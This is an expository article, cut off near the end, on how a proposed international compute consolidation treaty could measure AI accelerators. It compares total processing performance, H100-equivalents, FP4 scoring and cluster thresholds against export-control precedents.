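# Units for counting the AI accelerators covered by a compute consolidation treaty

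## What the treaty has to count

A compute consolidation treaty is a proposed form of arms control for artificial intelligence. Member states would gather their AI chips, above some quantity, into facilities declared to an international body, and inspectors would monitor what the chips do there. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models, such as NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. No such treaty is in force. The main draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by governance researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The draft contains fifteen articles, with notes on their precedents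 and reasoning.

Arms control treaties need units to define what they limit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by displacement, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Chips have no settled measure. They differ in calculation speed, memory capacity, data exchange rate and silicon area, and a faster chip may have less memory, so the measure the drafters choose determines which machines inspectors get to see.

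### Declared facilities, and the chips outside them

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a run performs) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Outsiders can't easily see a training run, but they can find and guard the hardware it needs. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that computing hardware is easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms because it is a physical asset.

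Article V of the draft, on consolidation, applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of chips whose combined capacity exceeds 16 H100-equivalents (the H100 is the NVIDIA accelerator used as the yardstick). MIRI's *Summary* compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Each state would have 120 days to find all such clusters on its territory, bring them into declared facilities and hand over a register listing their location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and the connections between the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the approval of the treaty's technical body. A broken chip would still count as a working one until that body certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage its components without permission.

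Governments would not have to own the chips or the data centres. A large data centre could stay where it is, in private hands, with inspectors inside. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Consolidation would make monitoring possible. It would also make a breakout harder, because other states can watch and disable a few known sites more easily than many scattered ones.

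The duties below the threshold are light. Owners may keep smaller sets of chips outside the declared facilities as long as they don't pool or network them into a larger set, rotate them between sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. States would also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, in case someone assembles a cluster from loose chips.

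The two halves of the draft, the cap on training and the line for clusters, connect through a simple product:

total operations = peak rate × share of the peak achieved × time

A single H100 that sustains half of its peak rate in a common 16-bit number format needs about eight months to perform 10^22 operations and about 64 years to perform 10^24. Limiting the rate available outside monitored facilities therefore limits how soon anyone could finish a forbidden run there. Scher and colleagues give this as their reason for measuring clusters in operations per second.

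### What is inside an accelerator

The H100 SXM (SXM is the form of the module that plugs into a server board) shows what else a rule could measure.

The H100's arithmetic units are its tensor cores, circuits that multiply matrices and add up the results. The chip has 528 of them (NVIDIA, 2022). Together they perform 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) in FP16, a format that uses 16 bits for each number. NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 TFLOP/s with an asterisk. That figure assumes a "sparsity" feature, which doubles the nominal rate when half the inputs are zero. The treaty uses the smaller, dense rate.

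The H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in five stacks beside the processor. This is enough for 40 billion model parameters at 16 bits each, with no room left for intermediate results. The chip can move 3.35 terabytes per second between this memory and its arithmetic units. Dividing its arithmetic rate by this bandwidth gives about 295 operations per byte moved. Software that does less arithmetic than this on each byte it fetches leaves the tensor cores idle part of the time.

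Links connect the chip to nearby chips. NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection between GPUs, carries 900 gigabytes per second, a little over a quarter of the chip's memory bandwidth. PCIe, a more ordinary connection, carries 128 gigabytes per second.

The last unit is the silicon die, which in the H100 measures 814 square millimetres and has 80 billion transistors. Die area is a loose guide to capacity because the same die is sold at different speeds. The full die has 144 of the repeating blocks that hold the tensor cores, but the SXM version uses 132 of them and the PCIe card uses 114. Export-control lawyers relate speed to area through performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance (TPP, a score that weights its operations per second by the length of the numbers) divided by the area of its logic dies. For the H100, this is 15,824 / 814, or about 19.4.

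### Sorting chips, summing clusters, setting national totals

Arguments about the right unit often go wrong because people want it for different jobs.

One task is to determine which individual products are AI chips and whether they are powerful enough to regulate. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), does this regularly. In January 2026 it eased its review of licence applications for China and Macau, subject to conditions, for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (BIS, 2026). NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. Both limits apply to one chip at a time, so they can't be used to decide whether a room with 500 of those chips is a large installation.

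Article V depends on inspectors being able to size a room of chips. They need a figure for each chip that can be added up across models and manufacturers, so that they can compare the total with the treaty's threshold.

The treaty also has to count each country's total. Article V sets no national ceiling, but its registers would let each side check the other's declared holdings against what the factories have shipped. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) attempt a rough version of this check for the whole world in *How to Catch a GPU*. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate bound on the largest hidden cluster. But they count chips, and a million missing chips could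 mean very different amounts of missing capacity. Before release, for example, NVIDIA rated the H100 at 3.2 times its predecessor, the A100, in dense FP16 arithmetic. The unit for a national total therefore has to measure capacity. It also has to be absolute because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's stock.

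Clusters and countries both call for addition, and addition rules some measures out. Here is the H100 again, with a second one next to it:

| Measure | One H100 SXM | Two H100 SXMs |
|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16 rate | 989 TFLOP/s | 1,978 TFLOP/s |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 160 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 6.7 TB/s |
| Logic die area | 814 mm² | 1,628 mm² |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 |

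Doubling the number of identical chips in a cluster doubles its computing rate, memory capacity and memory bandwidth, but leaves its performance density unchanged. For *n* identical chips, each with TPP *T* and area *A*, the density of the whole is *nT*/*nA* = *T*/*A*, so a hundred thousand H100s have the same performance density as one. The density of a mixed cluster is the average of its chips' densities, weighted by area. Performance density might still help with sorting chips, but no threshold based on it can separate a large cluster from a small one.

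Adding the link bandwidths of two H100s gives 1,800 gigabytes per second, but this counts a link between them twice because it has an end on each chip. Link bandwidth matters more for deciding which chips to count together. Sixteen H100s in sixteen cities have the same total computing rate as sixteen in one rack, but they are much less useful for training a model. Scher and colleagues count chips as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to perform workloads together. The 25-gigabit threshold is about 3 gigabytes per second, roughly 1/290 of a single H100's NVLink bandwidth. The draft therefore uses interconnect bandwidth to help decide which chips belong to a cluster, but not to measure the cluster's size.

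### Doing without a line around AI chips

The MIRI draft defines AI chips loosely, as "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations". The definition also covers hardware that owners could effectively repurpose for AI, and a bracketed note leaves the precise wording to an annex. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues prefer not to rely on the distinction between AI chips and other advanced chips, because "there isn't a bright line". They use a cluster's total capacity instead. A cluster needs monitoring if that capacity exceeds the threshold and its owner could configure the hardware to train or run AI models.

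NVIDIA markets even the H100, the chip used as the yardstick, for genome sequencing and scientific simulation as well as for language models. A rule based on a chip's primary purpose would encourage manufacturers to relabel their products. They would gain less from relabeling if the treaty counted a total regardless of purpose.

But the treaty still needs to define which individual chips count. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, which makes 16 H100-equivalents equal to between 48 and 160 PCs. On a literal reading of the draft, chips in the same place form a networked cluster, so an animation studio or a university computer room could qualify, which surely nobody intends. Other parts of the treaty need a chip definition too. Article VI would have inspectors track every new AI chip from fabrication onward, and a chip that has just left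 the factory belongs to no cluster. Contrary to MIRI's commentary, Koopmanschap and Barten write that enforcing any threshold requires an agreement to specify which types of chip it tracks. Their own analysis covers only AI accelerators and excludes consumer GPUs and ordinary processors.

Both positions can be right about different duties. The total is the better trigger for consolidation, but the treaty also needs a threshold for single chips to track production and decide which chips count toward the total. That threshold can be fairly rough if the treaty relies mainly on the total.

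### Five tests for a unit

*Does it track the prohibited activity?* The draft prohibits large training runs and measures them in operations, which favors operations per second as the unit. Other proposals also use this unit. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path* would regulate computing above 10^17 FLOP/s and *Keep the Future Human* above 10^18. For comparison, 16 H100s provide about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s at the dense FP16 rate. Scher and colleagues say that other properties, such as high-bandwidth memory, are also important in training but matter less overall than the rate of operations. They offer no measurements to support this claim, though the case for using operations per second depends heavily on it.

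*Can inspectors add it up?* A unit for Article V has to give a meaningful sum over different chips, which performance density cannot do.

A good unit is one that an inspector can work out from a chip's model number and published specification, with a laboratory test available if somebody doubts the specification. Satellites will be little help at the sizes that matter. Koopmanschap and Barten find that a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and can usually be identified by its cooling plant, whereas one of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Covered clusters can be smaller still. Verification will therefore rely on sales records, registers and visits, and during a visit it is much easier to count chips and read model numbers than to measure how fast the chips run.

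*Is it costly to design around?* Manufacturers will know the line before they design the next chip. If the only way to get a lower score is to build a less capable chip, the rule has done its job even when the chip lands just underneath. The trouble starts when a designer can lower the score and keep the capability. Performance density shows how: add another 814 square millimetres of idle logic to an H100, and if the rule counts that area the density halves while the chip calculates as fast as before. (Splitting a cluster into small pieces is a different dodge, which no choice of unit can prevent. Article V forbids it outright.)

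A useful unit has to stay meaningful as chips change. The A100 had no 8-bit floating-point format. The H100 does, and it performs twice as many operations per second in that format as in FP16, but on numbers half as long. A plain count of operations would treat this as a doubling of capacity, and it is an open question whether the unit should do so. Algorithmic progress is a separate problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability fall threefold each year. If that continued, a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop below a single H100 within three years to give the same protection. No unit can fix that, which is part of why the draft also restricts research. With a stable unit, though, the head of the technical body could lower the threshold immediately in an emergency, for thirty days, without reopening the question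 of what to measure.

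## Scoring a chip's arithmetic with total processing performance

Operations per second come closest to what the treaty would limit, but a legal text has to define an operation. US regulators learned this from their own rule. Their export controls of October 2022 multiplied a chip's operations per second, in trillions (TOPS), by the length of the numbers in bits. Companies objected that the rule didn't define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered publishing a practitioner's guide, decided to rewrite the rule instead, and came out with total processing performance:

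TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

BIS kept this score when it eased its China policy in January 2026. A version of the MIRI treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also uses it.

### What the formula counts

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate computations a chip can do per second, in trillions. Each computation has the form D = A × B + C, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of these steps, because each entry in the result is a sum of products. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because data sheets conventionally count the multiplication and the addition separately. For most chips, 2 × MacTOPS therefore equals the FLOP/s or TOPS figure that the manufacturer prints, and doubling that figure again would make the score twice as high as it should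 be.

The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. The length of the running total doesn't affect the score, so a chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the products in 32 bits is scored using a bit length of 16. So is a chip that multiplies a 4-bit number by a 16-bit one. Weighting by bit length puts chips designed for different formats on one scale. In the rule's example, 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second score 4,800, as do 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

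The rate is a theoretical maximum, assumed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its literature. If a chip's formats give different scores, the highest counts. This works well for chips with fixed circuits. One commenter pointed out that a programmable chip has no calculating rate of its own, because the buyer decides what circuits it will contain. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that its rewrite dealt with this, but the rule covers programmable chips without giving a separate method for them in its technical notes.

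TPP counts only the dense rate, without the doubling for sparsity. Sparsity turns some elements of a neural network into zeros, which the chip can skip, while quantization keeps every element and converts it to a lower precision (Qualcomm, 2025). TPP does count operations on these shorter numbers, but discounts them in proportion to the numbers' length.

It is easy to miss a factor of two when calculating TPP. On NVIDIA's developer forum, a user named hiro tried to derive the 54 trillion FP16 operations per second listed for the Jetson AGX Orin 32GB, a small computer for robots, and got half as many. Someone replied with a calculation from the hardware. The module has 56 tensor cores, each doing 512 multiply-accumulates on 8-bit integers per clock cycle, at 0.939 billion cycles per second. Counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations gives 54 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second.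 Sparsity doubles this to 108 trillion, and FP16 runs at half the 8-bit rate, so the 54 trillion listed for FP16 assumes sparsity. The dense FP16 rate is 27 trillion, which gives a TPP of 27 × 16 = 432, whereas an inspector who used the 54 trillion from the data sheet would get 864.

Many accelerators now have several dies in one package. The formula adds up all the processing units on an "integrated circuit", and the rule's note on area refers to "logic dies" in the plural, so a package with two dies gets one combined score. Otherwise, a manufacturer facing a limit on single products could halve a chip's score by cutting it in two. *If Anyone Builds It* defines the size of a cluster as the sum of per-chip TPP, which is the same whether inspectors add up packages or dies.

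### The same score in FP16 and FP8

NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion dense FP16 operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. On 8-bit integers it performs 624 trillion, and 624 × 8 is 4,992 again. The H100 gets 989 × 16 = 15,824 in FP16 and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 in FP8. The eight-point difference is rounding. (The treaty text rounds the H100's rate up to 990, which makes 15,840.)

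Under TPP, then, the H100's faster FP8 format adds nothing, because the rate doubles as the bits halve.

Memory doesn't raise a chip's TPP either. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, but its arithmetic rate is the same, so Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives it a TPP of 15,832.

The balance between formats is a convention that chip designers can depart from. The area of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the length of its inputs, so halving the length leaves room for up to four multipliers in place of one. The wiring that supplies them with numbers shrinks only in proportion to the length, which is one reason designers have usually only doubled the rate.

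### Where 4-bit arithmetic breaks the balance

NVIDIA departed from the pattern with the B300, which it began shipping in 2025. Its specification for the HGX B300, a server with eight of these accelerators, lists 36,000 TFLOP/s in FP16 and 72,000 in FP8, both with sparsity, and 108,000 in dense FP4. Halving the two sparse figures and dividing everything by eight gives the rates for one chip:

| Chip | Format | Dense rate (trillions per second) | Bits | TPP |
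|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | FP16 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
| A100 | 8-bit integer | 624 | 8 | 4,992 |
| H100 | FP16 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |
| H100 | FP8 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| B300 | FP16 | 2,250 | 16 | 36,000 |
| B300 | FP8 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 |
| B300 | FP4 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 |

Between FP8 and FP4 the numbers get half as long and the rate triples, so the score rises by half.

The specification lists the server's FP4 rate with sparsity as 144,000 TFLOP/s, only a third more than the dense rate. For the other two formats, the rate with sparsity is double the dense rate. An inspector who halved the FP4 figure as well would get 9,000 TFLOP/s per chip and a TPP of 36,000, the same as for the other formats, which is too low. A rule should therefore require the dense rate itself, not half the advertised rate.

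Under the US rule, a chip's highest score counts, so the B300 gets its FP4 score of 54,000. The treaty text on If Anyone Builds It uses the same formula but omits that rule. It defines its unit by the H100's FP16 rate, which suggests scoring other chips at FP16 too, but the wording also allows the FP4 score. The text's limit for a cluster is 16 H100s, or 253,440 points. An owner could therefore keep seven B300s outside the monitored facilities if they are scored at FP16 (252,000 points), but only four if they are scored at FP4 (216,000).

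### Training with 4-bit numbers

The FP4 score would matter less if 4-bit arithmetic were only good for running finished models. Training depends on many small adjustments, which tend to get rounded away because four bits can represent only 16 values.

Recent work suggests that developers can train large models with mostly 4-bit arithmetic. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) and did most of the matrix multiplication in 4 bits. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 62.62% for a version trained in FP8. The training run took about 7 × 10^23 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The MIRI draft would allow a run of that size only with approval and monitoring.

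NVIDIA sells 4-bit hardware and has an interest in the result, and a 12-billion-parameter model is small beside the largest ones. The team also kept some of the layers in 16-bit arithmetic, which costs more time than it may seem to. Suppose that 15% of the operations stay in FP16 and the rest run in FP4. At peak rates a B300 then averages

1 / (0.85/13,500 + 0.15/2,250) ≈ 7,700 TFLOP/s

or a little over half of its FP4 rate. An H100 with the same split between FP8 and FP16 averages about 1,720. On these assumptions the B300 is about 4.5 times as fast at training as the H100. Its FP4 score makes it 3.4 times as powerful, and its FP16 score only 2.3 times. Both are too low, but the FP4 score is closer. The comparison does assume that both chips reach the same share of their peak, which is generous to the B300, since faster arithmetic is harder to keep supplied with data.

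So the treaty would do better to copy the US tie-break and take the highest score. This would overstate the computing power that some owners use, such as a laboratory that runs simulations in longer formats on its B300s and never uses their 4-bit circuits. But an FP16-only score would have a worse flaw, because a manufacturer could slow down a chip's 16-bit arithmetic, keep the short formats fast, and sell a chip with a low score that trains models well.

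Even a chip's highest TPP score does not match how the treaty counts operations toward its cap on training. If Anyone Builds It counts a run's operations either as FP16 equivalents or as the raw total in the format used, whichever is higher. A 4-bit operation therefore counts in full toward the cap, but in TPP it counts only a quarter as much as a 16-bit operation. Sixteen H100s running at half their FP16 peak need about four years to reach 10^24 operations. Four B300s, which are under the cluster limit on either score, would need about 14 months at half their FP4 peak. The cluster limit therefore protects less against chips that are fast at short formats.

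The bit length is also unclear for the newest formats. In NVFP4, every block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average. Using 4.5 instead of 4 in the formula would raise the B300's score from 54,000 to 60,750. The US technical notes don't cover shared scaling factors, but a treaty annex could specify in one sentence which bit length to use.

### Peak and achieved performance

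TPP rates a chip as if every multiplier were busy in every clock cycle. Real software never reaches this peak, because processors spend part of their time waiting for data. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Measuring NPU Performance* defines utilization as the operations a chip performs divided by its peak. In principle, a processor at 90% utilization does the work of two comparable ones at 45%.

Kinara, which makes AI chips for small devices, calls the peak rate inadequate because it covers only a chip's multipliers and adders, and recommends comparing chips on standard neural networks. Companies that compete on efficiency have a reason to argue this, but the criticism also applies to data-centre chips. For the B300, NVIDIA doubled the speed of the circuits that compute exponentials, which language models need in their attention layers, but TPP does not count this improvement.

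Training runs typically reach well under half of the peak. Meta reported 38 to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model, which it trained in 16-bit arithmetic on up to 16,000 H100s.

Software can make a chip with a higher TPP slower than one with a lower TPP. AMD's MI300X has a dense 16-bit rate of 1,307 TFLOP/s, which gives it a TPP of about 20,900, roughly a third more than the H100's. When the research firm SemiAnalysis timed 16-bit matrix multiplications on both chips in late 2024, the MI300X reached about 620 TFLOP/s and the H100 about 720. SemiAnalysis attributed much of the MI300X's shortfall to AMD's software.

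According to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a higher TPP lets developers train models faster, and more cheaply because the chip does more operations per unit of power. The gain in speed depends on similar utilization across the chips being compared. A higher TPP doesn't necessarily make training cheaper, because the formula doesn't include power and a chip can reach a higher TPP by drawing more power.

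Inspectors should still score chips by peak speed rather than measured speed. Measured speed depends on how well the software is tuned, and an owner who wants a low score could tune it badly on purpose. Software can also improve after the inspection. A good enough update could bring the MI300X from 620 TFLOP/s a long way toward its peak of 1,307, but not past it, because the chip's multipliers and clock speed set that limit. Other states need to know what an owner could do with the hardware, and the peak is an upper bound on that.

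The peak is also much easier to administer, because nobody has to run the chip. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), exporters who use one of the licence exceptions must state the chip's TPP and performance density and attach a data sheet or similar document that shows what the chip was designed for and how it is marketed. The bureau then has 25 days to tell them whether they need a licence.

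This procedure relies on the manufacturer to report the chip's speed accurately. That is fairly safe in an ordinary market, because customers pay for speed and a company gains little by understating it. Under a treaty, however, owners could keep more chips outside the monitored facilities if the published rate were lower, and a state-owned manufacturer may have no outside customers who would pay for a higher one. Inspectors would then need to check the published figure against the number of multipliers and the clock speed, as the person who replied on NVIDIA's forum did for the Jetson.

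### The change of unit in 2006

For over a decade, earlier US export controls measured computers by a score with more inputs, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second. The formula included operations on both short and long numbers and had its own method for combining processors. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) announced CTP's replacement, it described CTP as difficult to calculate and poor at ranking computers.

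Much of the problem with CTP came from counting arithmetic on short numbers. Cheap processors had gained the ability to do this arithmetic quickly for multimedia, and including it overstated their scientific capability by up to a factor of two. CTP also failed to separate clusters of off-the-shelf processors from vector supercomputers, which are built to process whole rows of numbers at once. Officials considered the vector machines much more important for national security.

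Proposals to replace CTP ranged from counting processors to formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth. Officials found that all of them raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinates export controls, agreed on Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), and the United States adopted it in April 2006. APP counts only double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic and multiplies the peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for all others.

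Those two weights are meant to account for utilization. The bureau called 0.3 a "rough approximation" of how non-vector machines compared with vector machines over a range of applications. That may have been fair for the computers of 2006, but a fixed weight doesn't adjust when software or chip design changes. TPP leaves utilization out, so it is less realistic but has one less number that can go out of date.

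The decision to ignore short numbers has held up less well. It suited the scientific computing that regulators cared about then, but AI runs on short numbers. The A100 can perform 19.5 trillion double-precision operations per second. The B300, five years newer, can perform only about 1.25 trillion, because NVIDIA gave up most of that capability in favour of 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 would therefore have a far lower APP than the A100, but its TPP is at least seven times as high. The 2023 update to the US rules still uses APP for the combined performance of many chips in a computer, but uses TPP for single chips.

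CTP went wrong when cheap processors became good at a kind of performance that it counted but the regulators didn't care about. Any formula that combines several kinds of performance runs this risk. TPP combines fewer kinds, since it converts between formats by bit length alone, but the B300 shows that even this conversion can become less accurate within a few years.

A treaty's drafters should therefore expect to change its unit at some point, and the 2006 rule contains a workable method. For its lower thresholds, the Bureau of Industry and Security looked for a chip whose CTP matched the old limit, calculated that chip's APP, and rounded up. The lowest of these limits, 6 million theoretical operations per second, was about the performance of Intel's 386, a 1980s processor, and it became 0.00001 trillion weighted operations per second.

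## Adding up a cluster in H100-equivalents

The MIRI draft scores each chip with TPP but states its limit for a cluster in H100-equivalents. The two are one measure on different scales. Scher and colleagues set one H100-equivalent at a TPP of 15,824, the score of a single H100 SXM, so an inspector adds up the scores of all the chips in a cluster and divides:

H100-equivalents = (sum of the chips' TPP) / 15,824

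A room with eight H100s and 24 A100s has a total TPP of 8 × 15,824 + 24 × 4,992 = 246,400, or 15.6 H100-equivalents. Two more A100s would bring it to 16.2, above the limit on computing capacity. The room already exceeds the draft's separate limit of 1,280 GB on a cluster's memory. Dividing by a constant never changes which of two clusters is larger, so the H100-equivalent has the same merits and faults as TPP, apart from having a name that people in the industry can picture.

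### Two servers on the line

MIRI's two treaty texts use slightly different constants. The version on If Anyone Builds It gives the H100 990 TFLOP/s and a TPP of 15,840, for a cluster limit of 253,440. Scher and colleagues use 989 TFLOP/s and 15,824, for a limit of 253,184. The unrounded FP16 rate is probably about 989.5 TFLOP/s, half of NVIDIA's FP8 figure of 1,979 and midway between the two values.

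The 0.1% gap matters because H100s usually come in servers of eight and the limit covers clusters "greater than" 16 H100s, so two full servers are meant to be just small enough to be exempt. If the drafters adopt the US rule that a chip's highest score counts, each H100 gets its FP8 score of 15,832 and two servers total 253,312, which is 128 points over the limit in one text and 128 under it in the other. The simplest fix is to write the limit as a round TPP figure slightly above the total for 16 H100s, such as 254,000.

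Sixteen H100s perform 16 × 989 = 15,824 TFLOP/s in FP16, and one H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. The figures match because the number of chips in the limit happens to equal the number of bits in the format. Both appear in the draft's definitions, a line apart, and an official who mistook the first for a TPP limit would let each owner keep only one H100 instead of 16.

### Other meanings of the term

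Outside the treaty texts, "H100-equivalent" has a looser meaning. The research group Epoch AI uses it to report how much computing power companies and data centres have. For these reports, the choice of number format matters little as long as most chips double their speed each time the number of bits is halved. A legal limit needs a rule that gives a single count for chips that don't follow this pattern.

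Koopmanschap and Barten measure the size of a building in H100-equivalents. They equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with 10 megawatts, based on the power consumption of NVIDIA's H100 servers. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a 10-megawatt building full of them would hold more than 10,000 H100-equivalents by the treaty's formula. As chips improve, satellites that can detect only buildings above 10 megawatts would therefore miss clusters with more and more H100-equivalents.

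The B300, with its very fast 4-bit arithmetic, shows how far the counts can diverge:

| Basis of comparison | B300 | H100 | H100-equivalents per B300 | B300s allowed under a limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16 rate (TFLOP/s) | 2,250 | 989 | 2.3 | 7 |
| Dense FP8 rate (TFLOP/s) | 4,500 | 1,979 | 2.3 | 7 |
| Highest TPP | 54,000 | 15,824 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Each chip's fastest format (TFLOP/s) | 13,500 | 1,979 | 6.8 | 2 |
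| B300 in FP4, H100 in FP16 (TFLOP/s) | 13,500 | 989 | 13.7 | 1 |

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), an essay that proposes worldwide limits on AI computing, contains a comparison much like the one in the last row. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 B200s, which makes a B200 worth ten H100s. NVIDIA rates the B200, the B300's predecessor, at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in dense FP16 and 9 × 10^15 in dense FP4. Aguirre seems to have compared the H100's 16-bit rate with the B200's 4-bit rate. He calls the figures very rough, and they are fine for an essay. By TPP, though, a B200 is worth 2.3 H100s, because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, which offsets the B200's higher speed at 4 bits.

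MIRI's own definition leaves some room for this confusion, since it gives the unit as an FP16 rate "or" a TPP. The definition of a covered cluster refers to the sum of TPP, which favours the second reading, but a treaty should state which measure applies, because the choice changes the B300's count by a factor of 1.5.

### Why sixteen

Scher and colleagues justify the number 16 mainly by how long such a cluster would take to do something the treaty restricts. They assume that the owner trains in FP8 and reaches half of the peak rate, which they call "realistic but optimistic". Sixteen H100s then perform

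16 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

and reach 10^22 operations, above which a training run needs approval, in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. They reach 10^24, above which the treaty bans training, in two years. In FP16 everything takes twice as long:

| 16 H100s at half of peak | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
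| FP16 | 14.6 days | 146 days | 4 years |

FP8 is the right assumption because each 8-bit operation counts in full toward the treaty's caps on training. Owners could pass the lower threshold without anyone noticing, but Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with 10^22 operations have so far looked harmless.

The middle column is more troublesome. The draft has a separate cap of 10^23 operations on post-training (further training of a finished model), and it applies to models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. By Scher and colleagues' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and anyone can download the openly released ones. Sixteen H100s could break the post-training cap in ten weeks, which is a practical length of time. Four B300s, which also fall under the cluster limit, could do it in six weeks at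 half of their 4-bit peak. The explanation of the number 16 covers only the other two thresholds. On time alone, the limit gives decent protection against training a large model from scratch but little against retraining one that is already available.

A lower limit would help, but it would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find data centres with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 probably without much trouble. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They also want to leave hobbyists alone, and hardly any individual owns 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025.

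They mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible revision. According to a footnote, 16 is twice the limit that Yudkowsky and Soares's book If Anyone Builds It describes as clearly safe. With eight H100s, or one standard server, the times in the table double, but reaching the post-training cap in FP8 would still take only five months.

The 16-H100 threshold is a compromise between how long a violation would take and how small a cluster inspectors can find. No experiment has shown that 16 H100s are harmless, and Scher and colleagues describe the numbers in their draft as guesses that need more study.

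### Limits in other proposals

Two other proposals state limits only in operations per second. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10^17 FLOP/s and prohibit anything above 10^19. Aguirre would require companies to report models that run above 10^18 FLOP/s and would cap models at 10^20. Dividing a limit by the H100's rate converts it into H100s. At the dense FP16 rate, 10^17 FLOP/s is 10^17 / (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101 H100s.

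The result depends on the number format. If an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, half as many H100s reach the limit, and newer chips widen the range further:

| Limit (FLOP/s) | H100s in FP16 | H100s in FP8 | B300s in FP16 | B300s in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 (*A Narrow Path*, licence) | 101 | 51 | 44 | 7 |
| 10^18 (Aguirre, reporting) | 1,010 | 505 | 444 | 74 |
| 10^19 (*A Narrow Path*, prohibition) | 10,100 | 5,050 | 4,440 | 741 |
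| 10^20 (Aguirre, cap) | 101,000 | 50,500 | 44,400 | 7,410 |

For an owner of B300s, the choice between FP16 and FP4 changes each limit by a factor of six. Aguirre is aware that the accounting needs work and wants a standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a detailed technical standard for it. MIRI's use of TPP avoids most of this ambiguity.

Aguirre's limits restrict how fast an AI system may run, and an appendix to the online edition of Keep the Future Human describes the 10^20 limit as one on inference (running a trained model). A data centre with 200,000 H100s that served many separate models might never reach the cap on any one of them, but MIRI's limit would cover the data centre whatever it was running.

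MIRI's limit is by far the strictest in absolute terms, at about a sixth of the FP16 rate at which *A Narrow Path* would require a licence. The order reverses when each limit is compared with the training ban in the same proposal. Koopmanschap and Barten list the ban in *A Narrow Path* as 10^27 operations, which a site running constantly at 10^17 FLOP/s would take 317 years to reach. A site at MIRI's limit would reach MIRI's ban in two years. MIRI needs a tiny cluster limit because its training cap is a thousand times lower, and even with that limit, violators could reach the cap much sooner than under *A Narrow Path*.

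### The American quotas

The United States has already written a rule that adds up TPP. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced quotas for advanced chips. Eighteen close US partners were largely exempt, while China and other countries under arms embargo remained subject to the existing strict controls. Every other country got the same allocation.

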